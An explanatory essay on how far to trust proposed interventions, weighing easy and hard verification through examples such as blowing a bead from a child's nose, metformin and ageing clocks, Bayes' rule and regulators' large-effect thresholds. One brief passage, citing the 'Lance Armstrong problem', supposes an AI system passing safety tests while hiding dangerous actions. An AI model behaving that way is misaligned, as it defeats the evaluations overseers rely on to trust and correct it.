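# Judging Proposed Interventions: Easy and Hard Verification, and Whether a Problem With No Known Barrier Is Likely to Be Solvable

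## Two questions about a proposed intervention

An intervention is anything people do to bring about a stated result, such as using a drug, a training method or a research programme. Someone who hears of a new intervention has to decide how much to believe in it, usually without being able to test it themselves. Two disputes bear on that decision. The first is about how much trust should depend on whether anyone can verify the intervention, which means finding out whether it produced the result its proponents claimed. The second is about whether to presume that a problem is solvable or hopeless when nobody understands it and nobody has shown it to be impossible. Both disputes arise in medicine, mathematics, philosophy, self-improvement and AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend.

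The first of two medical claims comes from a nurse, who says that a puff of air from a parent will get a bead out of a small child's nose. *Efficacy and safety of the “mother’s kiss” technique* (Cook, Burton and Glasziou, 2012) describes the method. The parent seals their mouth over the child's open mouth, closes the clear nostril with a finger, blows until they feel the child's throat close, and then gives one short, sharp puff. The air passes behind the palate and out through the blocked nostril, and may push the bead out ahead of it.

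The other claim is that a daily pill will slow ageing. One candidate is metformin, a diabetes drug. On its web page *The TAME Trial*, the American Federation for Aging Research cites studies in which metformin delayed ageing in animals, and asks for money to test it in people.

A listener can ask whether the intervention in either claim has worked, and also whether any intervention could. There is little doubt that the bead can be removed, since doctors also use hooks, forceps and suction. With ageing, both questions are open, and they can have different answers. If metformin fails, some other drug may succeed. Confidence that medicine will one day be able to treat ageing is not, by itself, a reason to buy this particular pill.

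### What makes a claim easy to check

A claim is easy to verify if an outsider can establish whether it is true quickly, cheaply and with little room for error or deception. It is hard to verify if checking it is slow, expensive or ambiguous, or if its failure could stay hidden. These properties don't always occur together. The bead and the pill differ on all of them, though sometimes by less than one would guess.

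The most obvious is speed. *When are randomised trials unnecessary?* (Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues, 2007) puts the time to see the effect of the puff at under ten seconds. Measuring directly whether a drug lengthens life means following people until they die. In *U.S. agency will devote $144 million to studies that slow aging* (Leslie, 2026), Andrew Brack, who manages an ageing programme at ARPA-H, the US agency for unconventional biomedical research, says he wants trials "that don't last 20 years". His programme is therefore looking for a surrogate endpoint, a quick measurement that can stand in for the outcome that matters. Candidates include chemical tags on DNA, walking speed and facial wrinkles. *REPROGRAM* (2026), a trial protocol, uses a quick measurement of this kind. In the trial, 60 people aged 70 or over take metformin or one of two other compounds for three weeks, and the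 researchers then count worn-out cells in a sample of their fat. Somebody still has to show that having fewer worn-out cells predicts a longer or healthier life. Daniel Belsky, an epidemiologist at Columbia University, says in SAN's *Could GLP-1 drugs become the first longevity medications?* (2026) that it may take five to ten years before anyone can say definitively that a drug acts on ageing.

Interventions also differ in how much effort and money it takes to check whether they worked. For the bead, a glance up the nostril is enough. The metformin trial would follow more than 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 at 14 institutions for six years, and Fight Aging!'s *The TAME Trial for Metformin Remains Only Partially Funded* gives an estimated price of $45 million to $70 million. Metformin is a generic drug, so no company stands to profit from paying for the trial. Researchers proposed it about ten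 years ago, but Leslie reports that it never started for lack of funds, so part of the difficulty is financial rather than biological.

If a good result follows an intervention, whether the intervention caused it depends on what would have happened otherwise. A bead that has sat still for two hours would most likely have stayed where it was. *Common misunderstandings of evidence-based medicine* (Semrau, Aidelsburger and Israel, 2023) makes the general point that an untreated comparison group adds nothing when the outcome without treatment is certain. With heart disease and dementia, that outcome is uncertain. A 70-year-old who takes metformin and stays well might have stayed well anyway, so finding out whether the drug helped requires a comparison between groups.

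Even when a result is striking, its cause can be unclear. Rentosertib is a drug that Insilico Medicine designed with the help of AI to treat a scarring disease of the lungs. In September 2026, researchers reported that patients on the highest daily dose looked about three years younger within four weeks, according to "ageing clocks", computer models that estimate age from a blood sample. But Hindustan Times' *The evolving science around longevity, and its unknowns* notes that the trial could not distinguish slower ageing from the effects of treating the lung disease.

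Can anyone fake or exaggerate the result? It is hard to fake the removal of a bead that is now in the parent's hand, but much easier to exaggerate a success rate. *A Simple Pneumatic Method of Removing Foreign Substances from the Nasal Cavity* (1891) reports a Kentucky doctor's claim that the object flies out "nine times out of ten". The doctor, T. J. Slaton, also claimed only one failure in ten years of practice. When Cook and colleagues pooled the published case series, they counted 91 successes in 152 children, or 59.9%. Slaton need not have lied. He may have had easier cases, or better remembered his successes, in which he says he often blew the object ten feet.

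The pill leaves far more room for this, because whoever reports the result can choose the measure. The rentosertib analysis used six clocks. Patients looked younger on the four trained to predict age, but according to Hindustan Times, little changed on the two trained to predict the risk of illness and early death. Business Standard's *An AI-generated lung medicine may also 'cure' ageing, trial shows*, a reprinted New York Times report, says the drug lowered the markers of age on six clocks and does not separate the two kinds. The risk clocks probably deserve more weight, because a Yale review of 51 studies found that they respond dependably to real change in the body, while age clocks move in no clear direction. Ageing clocks are also noisy, and *Toward actionable interventions in human aging* records that Ryan Smith of the firm TruDiagnostic warned of a "reproducibility crisis" in them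 at a 2025 conference. The analysis also covered only the 42 of the original trial's 71 patients who agreed to have their blood proteins measured. Insilico's founder still compared the potential gain in lifetimes with the toll of every war in history, in The Next Web's *Insilico says its AI-designed lung drug lowered biological age markers*.

Last, harms may stay hidden even when the benefit is obvious. Even for the bead, the evidence on harms is weaker than one might expect. None of the eight studies that Cook and colleagues reviewed reported an adverse effect, but only two looked for adverse effects systematically. Still, a puff lasts a moment, and most harms would presumably happen in front of a doctor. Healthy people would take an anti-ageing pill for decades, and a slow harm that looked like ordinary old age would be very hard to spot. Metformin is a favourable case because it has been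 used for more than 60 years, though in people with diabetes. A new drug would have no such record.

Because these properties can vary independently, an intervention can be hard to verify for quite different reasons. Funding would make the metformin trial possible, but it would not fix a trial that relied on a misleading clock, because a larger trial would only make the wrong answer more precise. Sometimes no affordable study would settle the question. *Much ado about something* (2021), a paper about trials of public-health measures during the COVID-19 pandemic, argues that there may be no feasible trial that gives a reliable and direct answer, and that an uninformative trial can leave people more uncertain than no trial.

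In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei asks which tasks an AI system can learn and gives a different list of five properties: people agree on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the check has little noise, and solutions can be ranked by quality. Both lists include speed. Wei's list covers deception and hidden harm only indirectly, through noise, and these matter more when judging a pill than when marking an exercise.

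### Bayes' rule

How far should a successful check move someone's belief? Bayes' rule, in its odds form, gives the answer:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The prior is the probability someone assigns to the claim before considering a piece of evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

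A sceptical mother might give the puff odds of 1 to 20, a little under 5%. The bead has been stuck for two hours, and it comes out within ten seconds of her blowing. If the puff works as well as the pooled case series suggest, the chance of this is about 0.6. If the puff does nothing, the bead came loose by coincidence in one particular ten-second period out of the 720 in two hours, so Glasziou and colleagues put the chance at 1 in 720. This favours the sceptical view, because it assumes the bead would have come out by itself at some point. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 × 720, or roughly 430, so the posterior odds are 430 to 20, or about 96%. If the puff had failed, her odds would have dropped only to about 1 to 50, because even a technique that works fails four times in ten.

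The 1 in 720 serves as a false-positive rate, the share of ineffective interventions that pass the test anyway. A related quantity, the rate ratio, is how many times faster or more often an outcome occurs with treatment than without it. This ratio can be large enough to make a randomised trial unnecessary.

The calculation gives a different result for someone who only reads about the bead. Glasziou and colleagues note that doctors tend to record and report successes rather than failures. If thousands of parents try the puff and only those whose child's bead happens to come out write to a journal, the journal will have a success to print even if the puff is useless, so the likelihood ratio of a printed success falls towards 1.

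If the pill has the same prior and somebody takes it for a year and stays well, the odds barely change. With invented but plausible numbers, the chance of staying well might be 97% if the pill slows ageing and 96% if it does not. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.01, which leaves the odds at about 1 to 20. Poor attribution and room for flattery weaken evidence in this way, by making it almost as likely when the claim is false as when it is true. Delay and expense keep better evidence from arriving at all.

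### Solvable, tractable, solved

Discussing the wider question of whether any intervention could work requires three terms. A problem is solvable if logic and the laws of nature permit a solution, whether or not anyone will find it. It is tractable if a realistic amount of effort would probably solve it. It is solved once someone has a solution and has verified it.

A comment under *My AI model delta compared to Christiano*, an online post about AI alignment, illustrates the difference between solvable and tractable with the problem of counting how many true-or-false settings of a logical formula's variables make the formula true. Trying every setting and keeping a tally would certainly solve the problem, but this method is impractical for large formulas. With 100 variables there are 2^100 settings, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years.

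Often nobody knows even roughly how much effort a problem would take. A scale-free prior can express this ignorance by giving equal probability to each tenfold range of effort, so that one to ten years of work is as likely as a hundred to a thousand.

The counting problem is also a clean problem, meaning that it is stated exactly enough that people would recognise a solution or a proof of impossibility. The same comment contrasts it with choosing the refrigerator that best serves one's long-term values, a messy problem for which nobody can write down a calculation. Ageing is fairly messy too, because researchers do not yet agree on how to measure it. Drug regulators assess treatments for particular diseases, so researchers have had to define success as delaying particular diseases.

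A barrier is a proved or well-supported reason why no solution of a given kind can exist. Not knowing of a barrier is different from knowing that there is none. For some two thousand years nobody knew of a barrier to trisecting any given angle with ruler and compass, although one existed. Knowing that there is no barrier takes a proof or a working example, such as the bead on the table. For ageing, there are working examples in laboratory animals, whose lives some drugs and diets can lengthen, in some cases to more than double, according to Leslie. This rules out a barrier for those animals. It is also evidence that there is no barrier for people, but the strength of that evidence is disputed.

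People disagree most where they do not understand the mechanism, the chain of causes by which a problem arises or an intervention works. Biologists have named a dozen processes that contribute to aging, but *Geroprotective Effects of Drugs Modulating Metabolic Pathways* (2026) describes the leading framework for these processes as mainly a conceptual synthesis. Some conclude that a treatment probably exists, because nobody has found a barrier to one, and that someone may find it before anyone can explain how it works. Others conclude that people cannot repair what they do not understand, and that any particular pill is a guess. Opinion on AI alignment is similarly divided. *How difficult is AI alignment* sets out a ten-level scale of difficulty, from "alignment by default" to theoretical impossibility. *Understanding how hard alignment is...* reports that attempts to find predictions that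 would separate the view that alignment is hard from the view that it is tractable have not had much success, but suggests that finding out how hard the problem is may be much easier than solving it.

Both questions apply to metformin, which millions of people already take, as Michigan Public's *A cheap drug may slow down aging* (2024) mentions. If it does slow ageing, people have had a partial solution for decades, but the problem is still unsolved because nobody can tell whether the drug works. Weak checks also make it harder to judge whether a problem is solvable, since a long run of failures is weaker evidence against a solution if the tests would have missed a success. With a good check, people can search without understanding much. A parent who has never heard of the nasopharynx can try to blow a bead out of a child's nose, look to see if it is still there, and let a doctor use forceps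 if it is.

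## Why claims that are easy to check earn more trust

A parent who blows into a child's mouth to dislodge an object from the child's nose doesn't need to know why this works, because they can look up the nostril and see whether the object is gone. People who judge interventions by their results likewise don't need an explanation when the check is good enough, and much of their argument is arithmetic.

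Suppose a field has produced 1,000 candidate interventions, of which 10 work, and nobody can tell in advance which. A test detects 90% of those that work, so 9 of the 10 pass. How many useless candidates pass with them depends on the false-positive rate:

| False-positive rate | Working candidates that pass | Useless candidates that pass | Share of passes that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | about 1 | about 90% |
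| 5% | 9 | about 50 | about 15% |
| 30% | 9 | 297 | about 3% |

In Bayes' rule, the prior odds are 1 to 99. Passing the strictest test multiplies them by 900 (90% divided by 0.1%), while passing the loosest multiplies them by 3. The strict test is about as good as watching the bead, where the chance of a coincidence was 1 in 720. A researcher can easily create a test as loose as the other one by accident. If they can choose among seven independent measures, each with a 5% false-positive rate, a useless treatment has a 30% chance of looking good on at least one.

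Making the loose test more sensitive hardly helps. If it detected all 10 working candidates, the share of passes that work would rise only from 2.9% to 3.3%. Repeating the test helps more if its errors are independent. About 88% of the candidates that passed all six of six rounds would work, though about half of the working candidates would have failed at least once and been dropped. Repetition doesn't help if the same errors recur every time, as they might with a misleading ageing clock.

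Knowledge of the mechanism affects the prior. Suppose biologists understand the problem well enough to rule out 900 of the useless candidates before testing, which leaves 10 good ones in 100. Among candidates that pass the strict test, the share that work then rises from 90% to 99%. With the loose test, it rises from 3% to 25%. So understanding the mechanism adds a little confidence when the test is good, but someone with a bad test has to rely mostly on that understanding. To be 90% confident after a candidate passes the loose test, a listener would have to be 75% confident beforehand, so the test would add little.

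The figure of 10 in 1,000 is invented, and the result depends on it. If half of all candidates worked, one that passed the loose test would have a 75% chance of working. An easy check also has to measure the right thing. Doctors have been badly misled by quick measurements used in place of the outcome they cared about.

### What a false claim costs its maker

People also choose which claims to make. A seller who knows that a product is useless gains from lying only if the profit exceeds what the seller would lose if exposed, multiplied by the chance of exposure. When anyone can check the claim in ten seconds, that chance is close to one, and many would-be liars would probably keep quiet. If the makers of 900 useless candidates kept quiet, the effect on the odds would be the same as if biologists had thrown those candidates out. A listener can therefore give some trust to a claim they haven't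 checked if other people could easily check it.

Economists classify goods by when, if ever, buyers can judge their quality. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, trace this classification to Phillip Nelson, who in 1970 separated search goods from experience goods. Buyers can judge a search good, such as clothes, by inspecting it before they pay. They learn the quality of an experience good, such as wine, only by consuming it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality buyers may never learn.

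Repairs are the usual example of a credence good. Emons points out in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* that new brake shoes work just as well if the old ones had plenty of wear left, and that a patient who has lost a healthy appendix feels no different from one who needed the operation. Honest experts can also suffer, since a wisdom tooth that was in perfect condition at the last check-up may start to ache and the patient may wrongly blame the dentist. Customers know they can't tell whether a repair was needed, and Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) observe in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* that they still worry afterward about having paid for nothing.

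Nelson argues in *Advertising as Information* that advertisements inform buyers directly about qualities they can inspect, but only indirectly about qualities they have to experience. A shop gains little by advertising a red coat as blue, because buyers can see the colour before they buy it.

Most interventions fall into more than one class. *The Economics of Consumer Information Acquisition* (1980), a survey of the economic literature, recommends applying the terms to attributes instead of whole goods. The pill's price is a search attribute, and whether it upsets the stomach is an experience attribute. Whether it adds three years to a particular person's life is a credence attribute, because that person will never find out how long they would have lived without it. Trust that the seller has earned on claims about price and stomach upset shouldn't extend to the claim about the three years.

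Fear of exposure only deters people who know their claim is false, so it would not have deterred Slaton, the Kentucky doctor, if he believed his own figures. It also works only if somebody checks the claim and the claimant has a reputation or money to lose.

A further complication is that a seller can respond to easy checking by saying less. Lukyanov and Safaryan (2026), in *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking*, a working paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, model a sender, such as a government or a firm, that addresses a large audience about a proposition that is either true or false. The sender commits to a policy on what to announce before learning which it is. Any verifiable claim it then makes must be truthful, but it can stay silent or use a vague label that nobody can verify. Each listener hears the message, estimates the probability *p* that the proposition is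 true, and can then choose to find out for certain. The benefit of checking is *p*(1 − *p*), and a listener checks if this exceeds their cost of checking, which differs between listeners.

The authors conclude that when checking becomes easier across the audience, the sender does best to release a less informative message, because bold claims invite scrutiny. If the sender can also inflate the audience's apparent response, for instance with fake reviews, easier checking leads it to do so more often.

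The result depends on the assumptions. If the sender can only show hard evidence or stay silent, and can't use a vague label, easier checking could have the same effect or the opposite one. Lukyanov and Safaryan also cite models with a single listener in which the sender reveals more so that the listener won't bother to investigate.

The model is also hard to reconcile with the explanation about bold claims. The benefit of checking, *p*(1 − *p*), is greatest when *p* is one half and falls to zero at certainty, so a vaguer message gives people more reason to check. The sender's payoff is highest when the audience ends up certain of the truth, however hard it is to check, so any reason to make the message vague has to come from limits on what the sender can credibly promise. The paper gives a reason to watch for the problem, but little evidence of how common it is.

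A firm that dares not print "makes you three years younger in four weeks" can print "supports healthy ageing" instead. Easy checking has then removed a false claim without replacing it with a true one, but the listener can still draw a conclusion from the vagueness. Lukyanov and Safaryan mention the classic result that sellers tend not to stay silent when their evidence is verifiable and nothing prevents them from showing it. The seller with the best evidence shows it, the next best follows to avoid being mistaken for the rest, and eventually only sellers with bad evidence are still silent. Their model prevents this by assuming a small chance that evidence never reaches the public. Where there is no such excuse, a vague claim about something that would be easy to demonstrate suggests that the seller's evidence is bad.

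### Effects too large to be bias

Some results are so striking that an outsider can accept them without a randomised trial. On January 11, 1922, doctors injected a 14-year-old diabetic, Leonard Thompson, with an insulin extract, and twelve days later began giving him a purer one. His blood sugar fell and he survived. Six more patients responded well in February. *Virtual controls as an alternative to randomized controlled trials* notes that a fairly standard grading system would give this evidence a C because the patients weren't randomised. But doctors knew what happened to such patients without insulin, so they had little need for a comparison group.

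Glasziou and colleagues tried to turn the intuition into a rule by treating the effect of an intervention as a signal and the natural course of the condition as background noise. A lodged bead and a birthmark are stable, so there is almost no noise. Cataracts get steadily worse, so any improvement stands out almost as clearly. There is more noise with colds, which clear up by themselves, eczema and depression, which fluctuate, and migraine, which comes in episodes. Stroke prevention is the hardest case because most people who take a preventive drug wouldn't have had a stroke that year anyway.

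They measure the signal against the noise with a rate ratio. For the bead, there was one removal in the single ten-second period of treatment, against none in the 720 before it. Dividing by zero is impossible, so they count the none as a half:

(1/1) ÷ (0.5/720) = 1,440

The size of this number depends as much on the two-hour wait as on the puff. If the bead had been stuck for only two minutes, there would have been 12 periods before the puff, and the same puff would have given 24.

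Port-wine stains are birthmarks that are stable after childhood, and laser treatment takes about three months to show an effect. If a stain has not changed for 120 months and then improves within 3 months of treatment, the ratio of the monthly rates is (1/3) ÷ (0.5/120) = 80. Judging whether a stain has faded is more subjective than finding a bead, so the authors suggest taking a photograph every three months and asking examiners who don't know the dates to pick out the one taken after treatment.

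The last example is an operation for acid reflux, in which surgeons wrap the top of the stomach around the gullet. Reflux fluctuates, so one patient's recovery would be weak evidence that the operation worked. But in a series of patients, about 95% had abnormal test results before surgery and about 5% did afterwards. The exact numbers give a before-to-after ratio of 22, with a 95% confidence interval from 9.8 to 49.

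Glasziou and colleagues propose a rule with two conditions: the probability of seeing such a difference by chance should be below 1%, and the rate ratio should be above 10. The bead that had been stuck for two minutes would fail the first condition, because the probability of a coincidence would be 1 in 12. The second condition is there because patients who receive a treatment often differ from those who don't, for instance by being healthier to begin with. Simulations suggest that such a difference would have to be implausibly large to produce a ratio beyond 5 to 10 by itself. Hormone replacement therapy and beta-carotene, two treatments on which non-randomised evidence badly misled doctors, appeared to have only about a twofold effect. Glasziou and colleagues admit that any threshold is a matter of judgement and ask for tests on other data.

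A randomised trial can understate a real effect. Semrau and colleagues note that patients sometimes cross over to the other group, which dilutes the difference between the two.

This doesn't quite justify ignoring mechanism. Glasziou and colleagues compared their three examples against a standard list of signs that a relation is causal, and all three had a plausible mechanism. It is easy to see, for instance, how air pressure might move a bead. So we can't learn from these examples how far to trust a ratio of 20 for a treatment that nobody can explain.

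### Why striking results shrink

Peter McCulloch, one of the four people who proposed the threshold, later took part in a test of a similar rule. The team went through more than 80,000 comparisons in the Cochrane database, a collection of systematic reviews of health-care research. They looked for cases where a treatment had appeared at least five times better than the alternative in a randomised trial, and where a large later trial had made the same comparison. Only 44 qualified, and in 43 of them the later trial found a smaller effect.

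McCulloch reports in *The role of randomised trials in surgery* that the "five times better" rule was wrong in over a third of cases, where the later trial found no significant benefit. When the researchers raised the required ratio, the rule became fully reliable only at 20, which four trials in the whole database met.

Four trials are very few to base a rule on. If trials with such ratios were right only half the time, all four would still be right one time in sixteen. The researchers also chose 20 because it fit the data they had, so it needs testing on new data as much as the original 10 did. A low probability that the first result was a fluke may be a better sign of reliability. When that probability was below one in a thousand, the later trial confirmed the benefit in 19 of 21 cases.

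McCulloch attributes most of the failures to regression to the mean. A measured effect is partly the true effect and partly luck. Anyone who selects the most striking results will therefore include many lucky ones, and the luck doesn't carry over to the next trial.

Luck affects the results of small trials the most. Suppose doctors give a useless drug to one of two equal groups, and six patients die in all. Each death is equally likely to occur in either group, so the chance that at least five of the six occur in the untreated group is 7 in 64, or about 11%. The drug would then seem to cut deaths by a factor of five or more. If 60 patients die, the chance that at least 50 of the deaths occur in the untreated group is below one in ten million. Half of the striking first trials in the Cochrane check had 14 events or fewer.

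People tend to try a remedy when they feel at their worst. On average they would have felt better soon anyway, so many self-improvement techniques seem more effective than they are.

John Ioannidis and two colleagues found the same pattern in an earlier search of the same database, described in Stanford Medicine's *Studies reporting 'very large' effects of new medical interventions frequently wrong* (2012). They too looked for fivefold effects. When a first trial had reported one, adding the other trials on the topic made it smaller nine times out of ten. The typical odds ratio, which compares the odds of an outcome with and without treatment, fell from about 12 to about 4. That is still a big effect, so after a striking first trial it is often sensible to believe that the effect is real but smaller than reported.

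Regression to the mean is only part of the explanation, because small trials also tend to be worse trials. *The Impact of Study Size on COVID-19 Treatment Outcomes* compared small and large trials of the same treatments and found that the odds ratios in the small ones were on average 0.85 times those in the large ones, where lower means more favourable. For small trials published before the first large one, the figure was 0.81. A bias of that size could make a useless drug look mildly helpful, but an apparent fivefold effect would also require a lot of luck.

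The Cochrane check does not directly test the original proposal. Glasziou and colleagues set their threshold at a ratio of 10, twice the one used in the check, and had in mind fast effects on stable conditions. The check also left out the most obvious successes, because it needed treatments that somebody had thought worth a second, larger trial, and few people would organise one for a technique that visibly expels beads from noses. It does undermine the habit of taking a big ratio from a few dozen patients at face value. The puff's reported success rate has also fallen, from 79% (15 of 19 children) in the only case series that Glasziou and colleagues could find to 59.9% in the later pooled data, which is still a very good result.

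Researchers disagree about what to do with a promising result that doesn't meet the standard of evidence. McCulloch thinks small randomised trials are so unreliable and expensive that surgeons might sometimes do better to start with a large non-randomised study. *Randomization in phase II trials* argues that small randomised trials can be informative, and that "promising results" from a study with no comparison group make it harder to run a randomised trial later.

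*Treatment Effects in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies of Pharmacological Interventions*, which covers 2,746 drug studies, found no strong sign that non-randomised studies exaggerate or understate effects overall. But in 37.6% of the 346 meta-analyses, the two kinds of study led to different statistical conclusions about whether the drug worked, so the fact that errors cancel out across many drugs doesn't help someone deciding about a single drug.

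### What regulators accept

Drug regulators regularly have to decide when a result is good enough without a randomised trial, and several researchers have looked for a threshold in their decisions. Djulbegovic, Glasziou and colleagues (2018) found that larger effects in non-randomised studies were associated with higher rates of European approval. The European Medicines Agency had authorised 51 of 723 new drugs on non-randomised evidence, for 71 uses. The pooled odds ratio was 12.0 for the uses where the agency asked for no further trial, and 4.3 for those where it wanted one.

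The US Food and Drug Administration behaved similarly. In *US Food and Drug Administration Approvals of Drugs and Devices*, Razavi, Glasziou and colleagues (2019) found that 68 of 677 applications were approved without randomised trials. The pooled odds ratio was 6.3 where the agency required no further trial and 2.5 where it did.

Larger effects reassured both agencies, but neither study found a clear threshold. Most of the approved treatments would have failed the test that Glasziou and colleagues proposed, a relative risk of 10 or more. Only 9 of the American approvals reached that level. In Europe, the researchers had a relative risk for 50 of the uses where the agency wanted no further trial, and 16 of those reached 10.

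In *When are randomized trials unnecessary?*, Djulbegovic, Razavi and Hozo (2021) combined the two sets of decisions, covering 134 approvals, and analysed them with signal detection theory, which describes how people tell a signal from noise. They also applied the psychological law that people notice ratios more than absolute differences, so going from 1 to 10 feels as big a step as going from 10 to 100. They conclude that non-randomised evidence seems to be enough when a new treatment differs from the historical comparison by a factor of at least ten.

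The signal-detection study models what satisfied the regulators, so arriving at the same number doesn't confirm the original threshold. Checking whether the regulators were right would take later randomised trials, and a treatment approved without one may never get one. The study includes a call for more research on where the threshold lies. For now, a tenfold effect is a reasonable point at which to stop worrying about ordinary bias, provided the background is stable and the number of patients isn't tiny.

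The European decisions also show that regulators don't go by headline results alone. Imatinib treats a form of leukaemia driven by a genetic abnormality. In the most advanced stage of the disease, standard chemotherapy produced more remissions than imatinib, and remission was the outcome the studies were designed to measure. According to the European review, the agency still authorised imatinib because it could clear the abnormality, which chemotherapy almost never does.

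### Harms that a visible benefit can hide

A dramatic effect can be shown in a small number of patients, but a study that small can miss harms. The studies behind the European approvals had a median of 80 patients on the new drug. If a drug kills one patient in 1,000, there is only about an 8% chance of seeing any such death among 80 patients. If none of the 80 suffers a particular harm, its true rate could still be almost 4%. For the puff, with no reported harm among 152 children, the true rate could still be about 2%, assuming that everyone was looking for harms.

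Larger trials narrow the gap but don't close it. *Pragmatic clinical trials in the context of regulation of medicines* points out that even large pre-approval studies never include enough patients to detect rare harms, or follow patients long enough to detect harms that take years of exposure to develop. Regulators therefore have to keep monitoring a drug after it goes on sale.

The other arguments for trusting easy checks don't cover these harms either. A seller whose pill visibly fails will lose customers, but one whose pill slowly damages the heart may lose none, because safety over twenty years is a credence attribute. Success can also remove the comparison needed to detect the harm. As McCulloch notes, doctors excited by a new treatment often argue that it would be unethical to withhold it from half of the patients in a trial, and without those patients there is no untreated group to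 show the normal rate of heart disease.

A pill might smooth wrinkles within a month in nearly everyone but raise the risk of a heart attack over the following decades from 10% to 11%. Doctors could confirm the benefit without a randomised trial. The harm has a rate ratio of 1.1, well below the twofold effects that misled doctors about hormone replacement therapy, and a trial with a good chance of detecting it would need nearly 15,000 people in each group.

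## What to believe when success is hard to check

A government could find out whether an anti-wrinkle pill causes heart attacks by funding a trial with 15,000 people in each group, though this would be expensive. Even with unlimited funding, it couldn't find out whether the pill caused a particular patient's heart attack. If the pill raises the risk from 10% to 11%, it causes about one in eleven of the heart attacks among people who take it, but we can't tell which ones. Both answers are hard to verify, but for different reasons, and a listener should respond to them differently.

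### Expensive, slow and impossible checks

*LLM's Verification Problem* (2026), an essay on AI systems that generate text, separates tasks that are easy to check from those that are hard to check and those where the judgement is subjective. Anyone can find out whether a web address is real by clicking on it, and a program called a proof assistant can check every step of a suitably written mathematical proof. Interventions can be hard to check in more ways.

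Sometimes success is hard to check only because checking is expensive. If a city claims that its job training raises wages by 3%, researchers would have to follow thousands of people to confirm it, because wages vary so much for other reasons. But they know how to do this, and the result would mostly settle the question. The lack of a trial is then only weak evidence against the training, since perhaps nobody wanted to pay for one.

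Other claims get easier to check with time. A consultant's plan for entering a new market is hard to judge when the client first reads it, but six months later some of its predictions have come true or failed. That doesn't help a client who has to decide today, but it gives consultants a record that later clients can check. Repetition can also help when results are noisy. People could learn quite a lot about whether a pill works by comparing 25 treated migraines with 25 untreated ones, but little from a single migraine that fades after a pill.

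Checking can also take as much work as the task did. Wei gives the example of adding two 900-digit numbers, where the checker more or less has to do the sum again. An auditor who wants to know whether new software has removed every error from a company's accounts may have to redo the accounts. Some claims take much longer to check than to make. Someone can claim in seconds that fasting on Tuesdays prevents dementia, but finding out whether it does would take decades. John Wentworth and Paul Christiano, two researchers in AI alignment, disagree about how common such cases are.

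A retreat's promise of wisdom is hard to check because people don't agree on what would count as success. Two honest observers could watch the same graduate for a year and reach opposite conclusions, and a bigger budget wouldn't settle their disagreement. They could agree to count how often she loses her temper, but then they would be checking a different claim.

Deception makes success hard to check even when everyone agrees on the goal. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* calls this the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who passed drug tests for years while doping. An AI system that behaves well in tests may be safe, or may be good at hiding dangerous actions. Similarly, if a country trains its customs officers to refuse bribes and the number of recorded bribes falls, the officers may have become more honest or better at hiding bribes. Repeating the same test won't show which happened,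 so the country needs a test that the officers don't recognise as one.

Lastly, some checks are impossible. Nobody can rerun history to see whether a treaty prevented a war. Historians can compare many treaties to estimate their average effect, but they can't tell from that average whether a particular treaty prevented a war.

The difference between an expensive check and an impossible one matters because someone may still carry out the expensive one. The city has some reason to be careful about its 3% figure, since a newspaper or a rival party might pay for a study. A diplomat who claims to have prevented a war will never face a decisive test, so a listener can infer very little from the diplomat's confidence.

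### Three policies

One policy is to distrust hard-to-check claims by default and put the burden of proof on whoever makes them. Its supporters argue that most proposed interventions are useless and that weak tests let many of the useless ones through. In the 1,000-candidate example, only 3% of the candidates that passed the loosest test worked. Supporters expect most methods for changing one's own life to do nothing, and the rest to work a little, take a lot of time and wear off without upkeep.

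Another policy is to try whatever is quick and safe to test on oneself. Its supporters say that arguing about a technique often takes longer than trying it, and that it is worth risking an evening on something that could be useful for the rest of one's life.

The remaining policy is to look for indirect evidence, such as a good theory, the proposer's track record or the practical by-products of the field. According to *LLM verification* (2025), such evidence should matter more for claims that are harder to check, since nobody would need reputation if there were a perfect test for the quality of work. An unknown person can show that they have made a breakthrough in mathematics, but this has historically been much harder in economics. The essay predicts that as AI makes some kinds of claims easier to check, reputation will matter less for those claims and more for the ones people can check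 only against the world, with some effort.

### The self-help dispute of 2009

In 2009, members of LessWrong, a community blog about human reasoning, argued about how to apply these policies to self-help, especially cures for procrastination. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the blog, wanted practical advice backed by deep theories and controlled experiments. P. J. Eby, who sold coaching, preferred techniques that a person could test in minutes or hours, regardless of the theory behind them.

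Eby argued that a technique can be useful even if the explanation for it is false. The ancient Greeks, for example, used fire while believing it was an element. Eby had found good practical advice in a book supposedly dictated by a spirit from another universe. To decide what to try, he looked for instructions that described concrete sights and feelings with little abstraction, claims of an improvement on what he already used, and authors who had helped him before. He also thought that most self-help books repeat a few methods in different words, so there were fewer methods to search through than books.

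His critics replied that researchers use control groups because experiments on oneself are unreliable. Eby answered that it depends on what the experiment is for. A medicine that works for 99% of people is of no value to him if it doesn't work for him, so his own result is what matters when he chooses what to do in his own life.

One critic compared this to ignoring the odds in a lottery because all that matters is whether *you* win. Eby replied that someone can try 50 techniques, find 49 of them useless and still come out ahead, because the benefit of the one that works lasts more or less forever.

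Trying many techniques to find one that works can be worthwhile if the person can recognise it. Suppose that each of 50 techniques takes three hours to try, and that the one good technique saves an hour a week for ten years. Trying them all takes 150 hours, and the good one saves 520. But if each useless technique has a 30% chance of seeming to help, the person will mistake about 15 of the other 49 for good ones. Practising those 15 for half an hour a week each will take over seven hours a week, while the good one saves only one.

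Eby is right that an individual wants to know about one person, but that person still has to work out what caused the improvement, since they might have got more done this month anyway. They can partly fix this by building in a comparison. If a technique takes effect within a day and wears off as quickly, they can toss a coin each morning to decide whether to use it, and record how much work they get done. They will still know which days are which, so their expectations may raise the score. That may not matter to them if all they want is to do more work, but it should matter to anyone who buys the technique on their recommendation.

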